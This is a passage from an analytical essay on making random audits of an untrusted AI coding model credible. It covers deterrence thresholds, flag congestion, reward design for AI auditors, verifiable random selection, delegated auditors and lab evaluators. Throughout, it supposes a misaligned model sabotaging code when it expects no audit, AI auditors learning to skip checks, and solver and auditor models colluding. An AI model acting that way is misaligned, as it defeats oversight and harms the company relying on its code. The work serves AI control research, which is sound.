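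Repeating an audit is a better way to tell whether the first auditor did the check for pollution than for code. A pollution reading is a number, so a second measurement can contradict it even if the plant obeys the law. But if code reviewers report only "no violation found" and the model is behaving well, a careful second reviewer will give the same answer as a first reviewer who never read the code. The company can make second reviews more useful by also asking each reviewer to explain what the change does and which other parts of the program depend on it. However, a reviewer could have an AI assistant write that explanation, so planting violations is probably a more reliable way to test whether reviewers read the code.

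### More flags than people can read

Many overseers will have a trusted model flag suspicious changes for human reviewers. This saves human time only if the flags are few enough for people to read. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study a regulator that adopts AI to detect a firm's violations. When the AI catches a violation, the firm can modify it, and the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm, a problem they call congestion. Congestion is especially serious when people don't have time to review what the AI flags, and the AI's false-alarm rate then matters as much as how intensively it monitors.

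Suppose the coding model now writes 5,000 changes a week. A trusted model reads them all and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers have time to examine 250 flags. The reviewers recognise 80% of the violations among the flags they read. Violations are rare, so almost all flags are false alarms. If there are more than 250 flags, the reviewers read a random 250.

| Violations that the trusted model flags | False-alarm rate | Flags a week | Share that people can read | Combined detection rate |
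|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 250 | 100% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 15% | 750 | 33% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 5% | 250 | 100% | 0.48 |

In the second row, the company's trusted model is twice as sensitive as in the first, but the combined detection rate falls from 0.24 to 0.16. That is below the floor of 0.2 needed for deterrence, so a violation is worth attempting even though the trusted model reads every change. Having the model read fewer changes would not help, because the chance of catching a given violation would still be at most 16%.

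The calculation assumes that reviewers examine 250 flags properly and openly leave the other 500. Under pressure to clear the queue, they might instead glance at all 750. The records would then show that a person had reviewed every flag, and the real detection rate could be even lower than calculated. An overseer with a long queue should therefore let reviewers mark flags as unread without penalty. The overseer should also count false alarms before making a filter more sensitive.

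### AI reviewers and their rewards

A trusted model can do the whole audit. If a fresh copy reads each change, its reviews don't get less careful over the day or after a thousand clean results. But the model learned how to review during training, which can also teach it to skip checks.

Agarwal and colleagues set out how this happens in their game between a solver and an auditor. The solver weighs its gain from misbehaving against the lower reward it gets if an audit exposes it. The auditor receives a reward for each catch, pays a cost for each audit and pays a further penalty if the answer turns out to be fine. As in the inspection game, the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver misbehaves at the mixed equilibrium:

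rate of misbehaviour = (audit cost + false-alarm penalty) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

With an audit cost of 1, a false-alarm penalty of 2 and a catch reward of 10, the solver misbehaves 25% of the time. If a harsher penalty for the solver pushes this down to 5% for a while, the average audit brings the auditor 0.5 in catch rewards against 2.9 in audit costs and false-alarm penalties. Further training therefore teaches the auditor to audit less. As it does, misbehaviour becomes worthwhile for the solver again, which is the paradox of penalties in a training run.

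Raising the catch reward from 10 to 58 would lower the equilibrium rate of misbehaviour to 5%. That would be an expensive bonus for a human reviewer, but an AI reviewer's reward is a number in a training program, so the contracting paradox matters much less. There is still a limit to how high the reward can go, because an auditor with a very high catch reward learns to flag answers on slight suspicion, which causes congestion again if people have to read the flags.

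Because no fixed set of rewards reliably keeps the solver honest and audits rare, Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training. A controller chooses among eight sets of rewards by comparing how well the solver and auditor score on fresh problems after training on each set. The score is highest for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone and lowest for a wrong answer that it misses. A caught mistake scores half as much as a correct answer, and declining to answer scores slightly above zero.

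The experiment used programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote code or declined, and the auditor could then write one test that it expected the code to fail. Before training, the solver gave wrong answers to 61.9% of problems.

| Training method | Wrong answers at the end |
|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, detailed | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
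| Solver trained without an auditor | 62.2% |

The gap is large, but part of it comes from the solver declining more often. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver gave wrong answers to 56.75%, compared with 84% for the one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The adaptively trained solver also solved fewer problems, and it declined so often that it did worse than the untrained model under the principal's scoring. For a company, an assistant that declines too often is inconvenient but safer than one that answers when it can't solve the problem.

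Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be luck. The main results count the solver's mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the auditor kept checking. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of rewards can matter a great deal even when the models and the number of training steps are the same.

Planted violations could also keep an AI auditor checking during training. With the original rewards, auditing breaks even when 25% of answers are bad. If the overseer planted enough faults to keep the share of bad answers above that level, the auditor would keep earning rewards for checking however honest the solver became. The overseer could then stop training, deploy the auditor and continue planting a few violations to see whether it still found them.

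The overseer can also add more AI reviewers, which is cheap. Two independent reviewers that each find 30% of violations together find 51%. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest changes, together they wrongly flag 9.75%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that several auditors may leave the work to one another or set off chains of false alarms. Two copies of the same model are also unlikely to be independent, since they will often miss the same violations. The overseer can check this by giving both the same planted violations. If both find the same 30%, the second reviewer does not increase d.

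## Binding the overseer through automatic procedures

A company that decides on each audit separately has a thousand chances a week to save 10 by skipping it. The company can keep to its audit rate more easily if it sets up an automatic procedure once and lets it run. Someone with the authority to stop the procedure would then have to do so deliberately to leave a selected change unread, and this would leave a trace.

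Automatic procedures are better at preventing small lapses than at preventing a change of policy, because the company has more reason to switch them off when it would save more by doing so. A manager who wants to skip twenty audits on a busy Friday would save 200, and may not think that enough to justify asking an administrator to switch off the whole procedure. A company that wanted to give up auditing altogether would save 2,500 a week, or 130,000 a year, and needing an hour of an administrator's time would not deter it.

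### Letting software make the draw

The simplest procedure is a program that draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each change and selects the change for audit if the number is below 0.25. The program must run only after the model's submission is final, so that the draw cannot affect what the model submits. Because the program makes the selection, nobody can skip a change for being long or for following fifty clean ones.

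The engineers who maintain the program can switch it off or lower the 0.25 audit probability in a few minutes by editing one line. The program can also crash without anyone noticing. If the system treats a change that had no draw as not selected, every change after the crash goes into the product unread. Holding such changes back is safer, because a crash then stops the work and someone has to repair the program.

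### Why a model or a person should not choose

The company could instead tell a trusted model to audit each change with a probability of 25%. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether six language models can follow this kind of instruction: three with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In one task, a model was given two letters and had to pick one of them with a stated probability. Foster used nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%, and varied the letters and their order because models often favour a particular letter or the first option. For each probability, every model with public weights made 480 choices and every commercial one made 120, each in a fresh conversation.

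When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Four did so every time the probabilities were unequal, and Luna and Nemotron did so about 99% of the time. A trusted model that behaved like this would audit almost nothing if asked to audit at a rate of 25%, and almost everything if asked to audit at 60%.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows how far, on average, each model's choices were from the nine stated probabilities, in percentage points.

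| Model | Error without the tool | Error with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

With the tool, the errors are about as small as they could be, since even perfectly random choices would be off by about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others. Without the tool, the errors look moderate only because always choosing the likelier letter is nearly right at 1% and 99%, although it is off by 25 points at 25%.

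The models' choices were still not random when they were shown their earlier ones. When the stated probability was one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices. Independent draws would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48. An auditor that chose this way would get the average rate roughly right, but its choices would be too regular to keep the untrusted model uncertain.

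Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same weakness in eight older models. Asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved essentially the same way when its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to the maximum.

An auditor left to its own judgement also has to choose how often to audit. Foster studied this in a game where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. As in the inspection game, each player's equilibrium odds depend on the other's payoffs, so the first player should still choose an option half the time when the prize for matching on it rises. At the highest prize, the models that reasoned chose that option in 95% to 99.7% of replies, and 96% of the people in an earlier experiment chose it too. An auditor with this tendency would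 audit less whenever audits became more expensive, although the rate needed for deterrence doesn't depend on their cost.

The random number tool helped less in the game because using it was optional. Gemma requested a number in only 7% of its decisions at the two higher prizes. With the tool available, an informed opponent could still have gained about 4% to 14% against four of the six models. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that even strong models stop randomising against weaker opponents and exploit their patterns instead. Against a coding model that always seems honest, exploiting the pattern means stopping the audits. Where the right odds are known, Foster suggests prescribing them and supplying the random numbers. The company can go further and have the program act on the numbers.

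People might follow a stated rate better than these models do, since Foster notes that people tend to match probabilities. But a person who picks the changes to audit one at a time can still skip an audit to save effort, and a preference for short changes would bias the sample's estimate of misconduct.

### Holding a selected change until someone reviews it

A random draw does nothing if nobody reads the selected changes, so a gate keeps each of them out of the product until a reviewer files a report. GitHub, a widely used service for storing and merging code, supports such a gate. *About protected branches* explains that a company can block a merge until a named program reports that a required check has passed. The coding company could use its draw program for this, passing unselected changes at once and holding selected ones until the report arrived. If the company skipped an audit, it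 would then lose the change, much as the regulator in Ahmadzadeh's model punishes itself for skipping an inspection.

Administrators can switch the gate off, and by default GitHub's restrictions do not apply to them. The company can extend the restrictions to administrators, who would then have to alter the settings before merging an unread change. That takes only a minute or two, but it is much easier to spot than one missing audit among 250. GitHub also accepts a check with the status "skipped", so the draw program must never report that status for a change that is waiting for review. The company should also cancel an approval automatically if anyone edits the change afterwards, because otherwise code that the reviewer has not approved could go into the product.

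The gate is harder to enforce if there are too few reviewers. Suppose they can read only 200 of the 250 changes selected each week. After four weeks, 200 changes are waiting, and if each is worth 50, the company is waiting for work worth 10,000. Managers will want to switch the gate off, and reviewers will be tempted to approve changes without reading them. The company can prevent this by giving the untrusted model no new work while the queue is full.

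### Buying reviewer time in advance

If the company pays for reviewers' time in advance, it has no temptation to skip audits, because skipping saves nothing. If the program draws separately for each change, however, the company has to buy more than 250 audits a week. The number selected will usually be between 223 and 277, so reviewers who can read only 250 will fall behind in nearly half of all weeks. Paying for 280 costs an extra 300 a week and is enough in 98 or 99 weeks out of 100. Alternatively, the program can wait for each day's 200 changes and select exactly 50, which makes the workload predictable but delays every change by up to a day.

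Managers can end the arrangement by cancelling the contract, but with three months' notice, the company would have to pay another 36,400 before it saved anything. Giving the reviewers other work is much easier, so the contract should cover only audits. The number of contracted audits also has to grow with the model's output, or the 280 audits will cover a shrinking share of that output.

The company is tempted again whenever the contract is up for renewal after a year of clean reports. But it has a reason to renew, because the new audits would cover changes that the model has not yet written, and the company can still affect what those changes contain.

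### Making the rate slow to lower

Delaying any cut in the audit rate works for the same reason. Suppose a cut takes effect four weeks after the decision. Changes already in the queue keep their 25% chance of an audit, and the company has to consider how the model will behave at the lower rate. With a 5% prior probability that the model is misaligned, ending the audits would save 2.5 per change, but the expected loss would be 50 if a misaligned model found out and sabotaged everything.

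That comparison assumes that the model finds out about any reduction in the audit rate, so the company should tell the model before the reduction takes effect. A manager can avoid this delay by changing the rule that imposes it, so the rule needs the same protection as the rate.

Requiring a second person's approval can provide that protection. The company can keep the audit rate and the length of the delay in a file alongside its code. GitHub lets a company name an owner for particular files and block any edit that the owner has not approved. The owner could be the head of security, whose budget does not benefit from fewer audits. A manager who wanted a lower rate would have to persuade the owner or have an administrator remove the requirement. This fails if the owner answers to that manager or approves edits without questioning them. It also fails if someone leaves the rate at 25% but narrows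 the range of changes that the draw covers, so the owner should have to approve that range as well.

The delay hurts the company when it has a good reason to audit less. At a prior of 0.1%, ending the audits would lower its expected loss from 2.5 to 1 per change, so waiting four weeks adds 6,000 to its total expected loss.

### Proving that the draws were honest

A company that draws its audit sample in private could redraw until it liked the result. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* discusses a case that raised a similar suspicion. The US Internal Revenue Service selects taxpayers at random for intensive audits, with odds of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 30,000. It selected both James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two men whom President Trump disliked. This could have been chance, but outsiders couldn't tell because the process is opaque.

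The company can prove that its draws were honest by committing to them in advance. For this it needs a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Anyone can compute the string from the data, but nobody can feasibly recover well-chosen secret data from the string, or find two sets of data with the same string. Each week then goes as follows:

1. The company picks a long random number, the *seed*, and keeps it secret.
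2. It publishes the hash of the seed. It can no longer switch to another seed, because the hash would not match.
3. When the model submits a change, the program hashes the seed together with the change's serial number and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is below 0.25, the change goes to a reviewer.
5. At the end of the week, the company publishes the seed. Anyone can check it against the hash and repeat all thousand draws.

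Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) reports that the computer scientist Ed Felten proposed the same method for random searches at airports. The security agency would commit to a hidden random value each morning, and at the end of the day the public could verify that it had not picked people because it disliked their looks.

The company could still cheat by trying many seeds before publishing a hash. The best of a thousand seeds would select only about 206 changes, and the best of a million about 185. To prevent this, several parties can create the seed together. In *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020), each party commits to a random share and reveals it only after all the others have committed. The sum of the shares determines the draw. Suppose three parties want to pick one change out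 of a thousand and contribute 412, 87 and 906. The sum is 1,405, and dividing by 1,000 leaves a remainder of 405, so they pick change 405. The result is random as long as one party chooses its share at random, even if the others collude. A party might refuse to reveal its share if it disliked the likely result, so Educated Guesswork suggests choosing parties whose reputations would suffer badly if they refused.

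With a *verifiable random function*, the company never has to publish a seed. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes it as a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company enters a change's serial number and gets a random-looking output and a proof that the output is correct. Each serial number has only one valid output, so the company cannot redraw. It can also prove a single draw without revealing the others. But anyone who obtains the secret key can predict every draw, and some versions guarantee a single output only if the company generated its keys properly. The company could also try many keys before publishing one, just as it could try many seeds.

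A public randomness beacon avoids this problem by publishing new random numbers on a fixed schedule, outside the company's control. NIST, the American standards institute, runs a beacon that signs and time-stamps its numbers. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists selecting government officials for financial audits as a possible use. Nobody can leak the draw before the number appears. The changes have to be final by then, because anyone can work out the draw afterwards. The company also has to publish in advance its method for turning the number into a list of changes, since it could otherwise choose the method that gave the most convenient list. Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, likewise says that public randomness needs a precisely specified process to go with it.

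Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, turn this into a complete procedure, using a beacon that publishes a number every three seconds. The coding company would hash each finished change and register the signed list of hashes with several independent servers. The beacon number from two rounds later would determine which changes the company must audit, and the servers would sign receipts. The selection is unbiased if the beacon is sound and at least one of the required servers is honest. Committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds on a laptop, so the computation is negligible next to the work of an audit.

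Karamuk and colleagues also show how much damage secret redraws can do. In their example, someone holds 1,000 items, ten of them flawed, and has to reveal a random tenth. A single draw misses all ten flaws 35% of the time. If the holder can secretly draw five times and show only the best result, the flaws stay hidden 88% of the time. Their servers therefore accept only one list under each agreed name, such as "week 41", and an abandoned draw counts as a failed audit. This rule stops a data holder from redrawing to hide flaws, and it would also stop an AI overseer from redrawing to get fewer or easier audits.

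These methods cannot reveal changes that the company left off the list. They also cannot show that anyone carried out the audits. Educated Guesswork concedes that a tax office could cheat by not auditing someone it had selected.

### Checking the record

Every selected change should have a review report, so an inspector who can see both the draws and the reports only has to compare them. Karamuk and colleagues count a selected item as failed if the holder does not reveal it, and the inspector can treat a missing report the same way.

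An inspector who sees only the weekly totals needs some statistics. If the company draws separately for each of n changes at a rate p, the average number of audits is np. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is

√(np(1 − p))

If the company announces a 25% audit rate and makes 1,000 changes a week, the average is 250 audits a week, with a standard deviation of about 13.7. A total of 210 is 2.9 standard deviations below the average. If the company followed the announced procedure, a total that low would occur only about once in 600 weeks, so it is a warning that the company may have lowered the rate, left changes out of the draw or skipped audits.

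Smaller lapses take longer to detect. If the company skips one selected audit in twenty, its real rate is 23.75%, which is below the deterrence threshold. It will carry out about 237 audits in an average week, which nobody would find suspicious. Over ten weeks, it will carry out about 2,375 instead of 2,500. The standard deviation for 10,000 changes is 43, so this shortfall is also 2.9 standard deviations.

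The total may be right even if the company audits the wrong changes. Suppose 200 of the week's changes were long. Reviewers should have read about 50 of these, with a standard deviation of about 6, so if they read only 32, they may have replaced long changes with short ones. If the program draws separately for each change, a total of exactly 250 should come up in only about 3% of weeks, so getting that total every week suggests that someone is filling a quota, as Gemma did in Foster's experiment.

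None of these checks shows whether the reviews were careful. For that, the company still needs planted violations.

### Urgent changes and new risks

A procedure that nobody can easily interrupt will sometimes delay something important. Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* acknowledges that such rules can slow down urgent changes. Suppose a company's website is down, which costs it 500 an hour, and the model has written the repair. If the draw selects the repair for a review that takes four hours, the company loses 2,000 during the review. After one such experience, an administrator might switch off the gate in the next emergency and forget to switch it back on.

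The company should therefore plan for emergencies. It can let a manager, but never the model, release a change immediately, provided a reviewer audits *every* such change within a day. The model keeps its gain if the audit comes after release, but because the audit is certain, a violation still has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −2.2. Each emergency release costs 10 in audits instead of an average of 2.5, which gives managers some reason not to declare emergencies just to avoid the queue. An audit after release cannot undo a leak, so the emergency route should exclude changes that could cause irreversible harm.

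Risks can also grow. If the company gives the model access to its payment system, the deterrence threshold might rise to about 42%, the same as for the login system. The delay and the second signature should therefore apply only to reductions in the audit rate, so that a manager can raise it the same day. At the higher rate, the 280 audits already paid for would cover only about 670 changes a week, so the company would have to give the model less work until it found more reviewers.

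The company can write some of these differences into the procedure from the start. The program could use a separate cut-off for each group of changes, such as 3% for help pages. Educated Guesswork describes another method, which gives members of a riskier group two entries in the draw instead of one. Either way, the company has to assign changes to groups before the draw, or someone could move a selected change into a safer group afterwards.

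### A random minimum beneath targeted audits

No rule written in advance can account for everything the company later learns. If a trusted model flags a change, or the change resembles code that caused a leak last month, a reviewer should read it even if the random draw did not select it. Letting managers add audits does not weaken the company's commitment as long as they cannot remove any. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* describes a similar rule for airport security, which always selects people on a search list and selects everyone else with a probability of 5%. With additional cryptography, travellers can check that the agency followed the rule without learning whether they were selected from the list or at random.

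The coding company could first draw a quarter of all changes at random and then use its spare reviewers on the most suspicious of the rest. With 280 audits paid for each week, about 30 would be left for these suspicious changes. Drawing the random sample first keeps it fair. The company can estimate the rate of misconduct from the randomly selected changes, including any that also looked suspicious, and leave out those it chose on suspicion alone. The system that Karamuk and colleagues designed similarly uses separate labels for selected items and items that the holder reveals voluntarily.

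Targeted audits could in theory allow a lower random minimum. If they cover a share t of violations and the random minimum is f, a violation gets an audit with probability

t + (1 − t)f

With t = 10%, a minimum of about 17% would reach the 25% threshold. But the company would have to know t for the violations the untrusted model would actually attempt. If t were zero for those, the model would have an expected payoff of about 0.33 from each. It is safer to keep the random minimum above 25% and not count on targeted audits for deterrence.

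Random audits will also look less productive than targeted ones. If targeted audits find a bug in one change out of five and random audits in one out of fifty, a manager who compares the two figures will want to move reviewers to targeted audits. The company should therefore give random audits a separate budget and require the same second signature to take money from it as to lower the audit rate.

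## Binding the overseer through other people and institutions

Whoever can install an automatic procedure can usually remove it. A company that wants a stronger commitment has to involve people it doesn't control, so that it can't end the audits without their agreement, or at least without their noticing.

### Letting someone else decide

A government can strengthen its commitment to a tax audit policy by delegating the audits. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study a government that can bind itself only to the totals of its audit policy, because outsiders can't verify how it divides the audit budget. If the government runs the audits itself, promising those totals achieves less than full commitment would. If it delegates them to a manager whose pay depends on the same totals, it does as well as a fully committed government, even though outsiders can verify no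 more than before.

The coding company could likewise promise 250 audits a week, but outsiders would not see which changes it audited. A product manager would be tempted to use those audits on changes that probably contain bugs. A separate audit department has less reason to do so if its pay doesn't depend on the product. If the department also has a weekly budget of 2,500 that it can use only for random audits, it saves nothing by skipping one.

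Delegation can help even if the auditor is no better at auditing than the company. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) compares a principal who monitors an agent personally with one who hires a supervisor to monitor in the same way. Neither can commit to monitoring. Hiring the supervisor is still profitable, because it lets the principal control everyone's incentives better and commit to a wider range of wages. An AI model earns no wages, so the benefit for the coding company would come mainly from the auditor's incentives.

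### How large a bonus the auditor needs

Suppose the company hires an outside firm that decides for itself which changes to audit. The firm bears the cost of 10 per audit and receives a bonus B for each violation it finds. If the model is known to be misaligned and sabotages a change with probability q, auditing that change is worthwhile for the firm when

qdB ≥ c

The violation rate therefore settles at c/(dB). This matches the result Agarwal and colleagues derive for their AI auditor, if audits never miss a violation and false alarms carry no penalty. The audit rate stays at 25% because the model is still indifferent at that rate.

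| Bonus per violation found | Violation rate | Average time between bonuses | Company's loss per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25% | Under 3 days | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.125% | 4 weeks | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.0125% | 40 weeks | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125% | Nearly 8 years | 2.51 |

A bonus of 1,000 has no effect because it equals the harm the company suffers from each violation, so the firm has no more reason to audit than the company already had. Larger bonuses bring the company's loss close to 2.5, its loss under full commitment, and cost no more on average because the firm collects them less often.

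The company doesn't know whether its model is misaligned, though, so the bonus has to be much larger. If the prior probability of misalignment is 5%, holding a misaligned model to a violation rate of 0.125% takes a bonus of 200,000 instead of 10,000. There is also a 95% chance that the model is aligned, in which case the firm would spend 130,000 a year on audits and never earn a bonus.

The firm would notice this. If it considers one change at a time, it stops auditing after about 1,000 clean audits in a row, which takes about four weeks at 250 audits a week. The company itself would stop after four in a row. A large bonus therefore only delays the collapse of the audits.

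Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, find a similar problem in a model of governments that pay private auditors to inspect AI companies. Good auditing tools are expensive, and the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. If the government mainly rewards auditors for catching unsafe behaviour, they stop investing in better tools, because companies adapt to good auditors and leave little to catch. Bova et al. recommend paying auditors for every audit unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found.

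This works in their model because companies see how good their auditor is before deciding how safely to behave. A bad auditor soon faces unsafe companies and risks exposure. But the coding model can't see whether anyone reads its changes, so a firm that skipped every audit of an honest model would never miss a violation and always get paid. The company would again have to plant violations. If 5% of the changes in the firm's queue contained one, a penalty of 250 for each miss would be just enough to make an audit costing 10 worthwhile.

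### Collusion, private deals and false accusations

An auditor's independence is useful only if nobody can corrupt the auditor. In tax enforcement, a taxpayer might bribe the auditor. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* finds that collusion limits what a principal can commit to through a supervisor, although hiring the supervisor remains profitable. An untrusted model has no money to offer, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that AI solvers and auditors may also collude, which is a reason to choose an AI auditor as different from the untrusted model as possible.

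The company may be the more likely partner for a corrupt auditor. Suppose it publicly promises the audit firm a bonus of 10,000 per violation, and the firm expects to earn about 2,500 a week in bonuses and spend as much on audits. The company could secretly offer the firm 500 a week not to audit. The firm would gain 500 a week and the company would save 2,000, for as long as the model believed in the public contract. A model that expected such a deal would not be convinced by the contract that audits would happen, however large the bonus.

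One defence is to give the auditor something valuable to lose. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) proposes letting licensed auditors earn unusually high profits and revoking the licences of those caught helping tax evaders. The government can then keep taxpayers honest with a low audit rate.

This protection could be expensive for the coding company. The company and the audit firm together save 130,000 a year if they secretly drop the audits. Suppose a year of false reports has a 20% chance of being discovered, and the firm would otherwise keep its licence for five more years. The firm then has to earn a profit of 10 on every audit for its expected loss to match the saving, which doubles the price to 20. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a profit of 4 would be enough. It may be cheaper to make false reports easier to detect, for example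 by letting a customer or an insurer inspect the records and veto changes to the contract.

An auditor who gains from finding faults may also invent them. A bonus of 10,000 gives the firm a reason to call an ordinary bug sabotage. False accusations waste good models and raise the deterrence threshold. If the firm accused the model in half of its audits of honest changes, the threshold would double from 25% to 50%. If it did so in more than 75% of them, no audit rate would deter the model. Someone other than the firm therefore has to confirm each accusation before it earns a bonus or the company acts on it.

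Delegation can also be inefficient even when nobody is corrupt. Di Porto and his co-authors used Italian tax audits to estimate the loss from decentralised enforcement compared with a policy the authority commits to in advance. An auditor will pursue its own aims, which may differ from deterring the model at the lowest cost. Paying the auditor a fixed fee to carry out random audits at a fixed rate seems safer than offering a bonus and letting it choose how often to audit.

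### When a reputation is worth protecting

An overseer might keep to its audits without any contract because it wants future models to believe it. Suppose the coding company skips a week of audits and saves 2,500. There is a probability r that the lapse comes to light, after which the model no longer believes the company's promises. From then on, the company loses 12.5 per change instead of 2.5, or 10,000 more a week. If this lasts for T weeks, skipping the audits doesn't pay when

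10,000rT ≥ 2,500

If lapses are always discovered, the company has a good reason to keep auditing even if the damage to its reputation would last only two days. If they are discovered 1% of the time, the damage has to last at least 25 weeks. A public record of the draws and the audit reports would raise r, the chance that a lapse is discovered, and so make reputation much more effective.

The company has less incentive to carry out audits when it trusts the model more. At a prior of 0.5%, it loses only 5 per change without commitment, so if its audits are not believed, it loses an extra 2,500 a week instead of 10,000. If skipping an audit has a 1% chance of being exposed, the damage would have to last 100 weeks to make skipping unprofitable.

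Reputation works less well when model generations are short. Suppose the company replaces its model every 26 weeks, and each new model starts with no knowledge of how the company treated the previous one. With a 1% chance of exposure, the remaining time is barely long enough for reputation to matter in the first week or two, and too short after that. A model that knew its replacement date would also expect the company to skip audits near the end. A good reputation would then have little value just before that point, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week in turn.

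An overseer's reputation can outlast a model if its record is public, because later models may read about the record in their training data or look it up. A single well-known lapse could therefore damage the overseer's credibility with several generations of models. Later models would not learn in these ways about lapses, or years of faithful auditing, that nobody outside the company could see.

Competition also shortens the time a company has to benefit from its reputation. A rival that skips its audits saves 2.5 per change and releases its work sooner. If the coding company thinks it has a 5% chance each week of losing its business to such a rival, it expects to last about 20 weeks. That is less than the 25 weeks it would need in the example, so it would drop the audits even if it cared about its reputation for as long as it survived.

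### What a company promises in its own framework

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit the risks of their models. A framework could state what share of a model's outputs the developer will audit at random. Anyone, including a model, could then compare the promise with what the developer does.

However, the developer can usually rewrite its own framework. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reputation argument predicts that a developer facing competition will drop such a burdensome promise. A promise to audit a sample of code might last longer, because a pause would set a developer back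 far more than the audits would. But a model that knows about the change has a reason to doubt that any voluntary promise is permanent.

Outside reviewers can make weak arguments in company reports more embarrassing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized the small sample and framing of a survey about model use. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its independence makes its criticism more credible, but it cannot make a company carry out an audit.

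A review of the monitoring itself is more useful for deterrence. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misalignment, and found several new vulnerabilities. Such a test can show that the detection rate is lower than the overseer believes, but not whether people keep reading what the system flags after the testers leave.

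### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can see much of what its employees see. They could check whether the company carries out its internal audits, which someone who only tests the released model can't do.

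The companies and the evaluators first had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without it. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

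The dispute matters for commitment because an evaluator who finds missing audits but can't report them does little to deter a lapse. In the reputation example, a developer that could block such reports would keep r low no matter how closely the evaluators looked.

Anthropic has since waived its right to block METR's publications, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It can still ask METR to remove narrowly defined information, such as customer data or details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

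Business ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. An evaluator with a large contract to protect is in much the same position as the audit firm that takes 500 a week to do nothing, even if nobody makes an explicit offer.

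OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo will examine, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo will see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

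Apollo can report that it was unable to assess a claim, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep good records of its internal monitoring. But a developer could satisfy Apollo by relying on automated monitoring, without auditing a random sample. The agreement also lasts only four months, and thezvi argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell evaluators that a colleague has switched off the audits.

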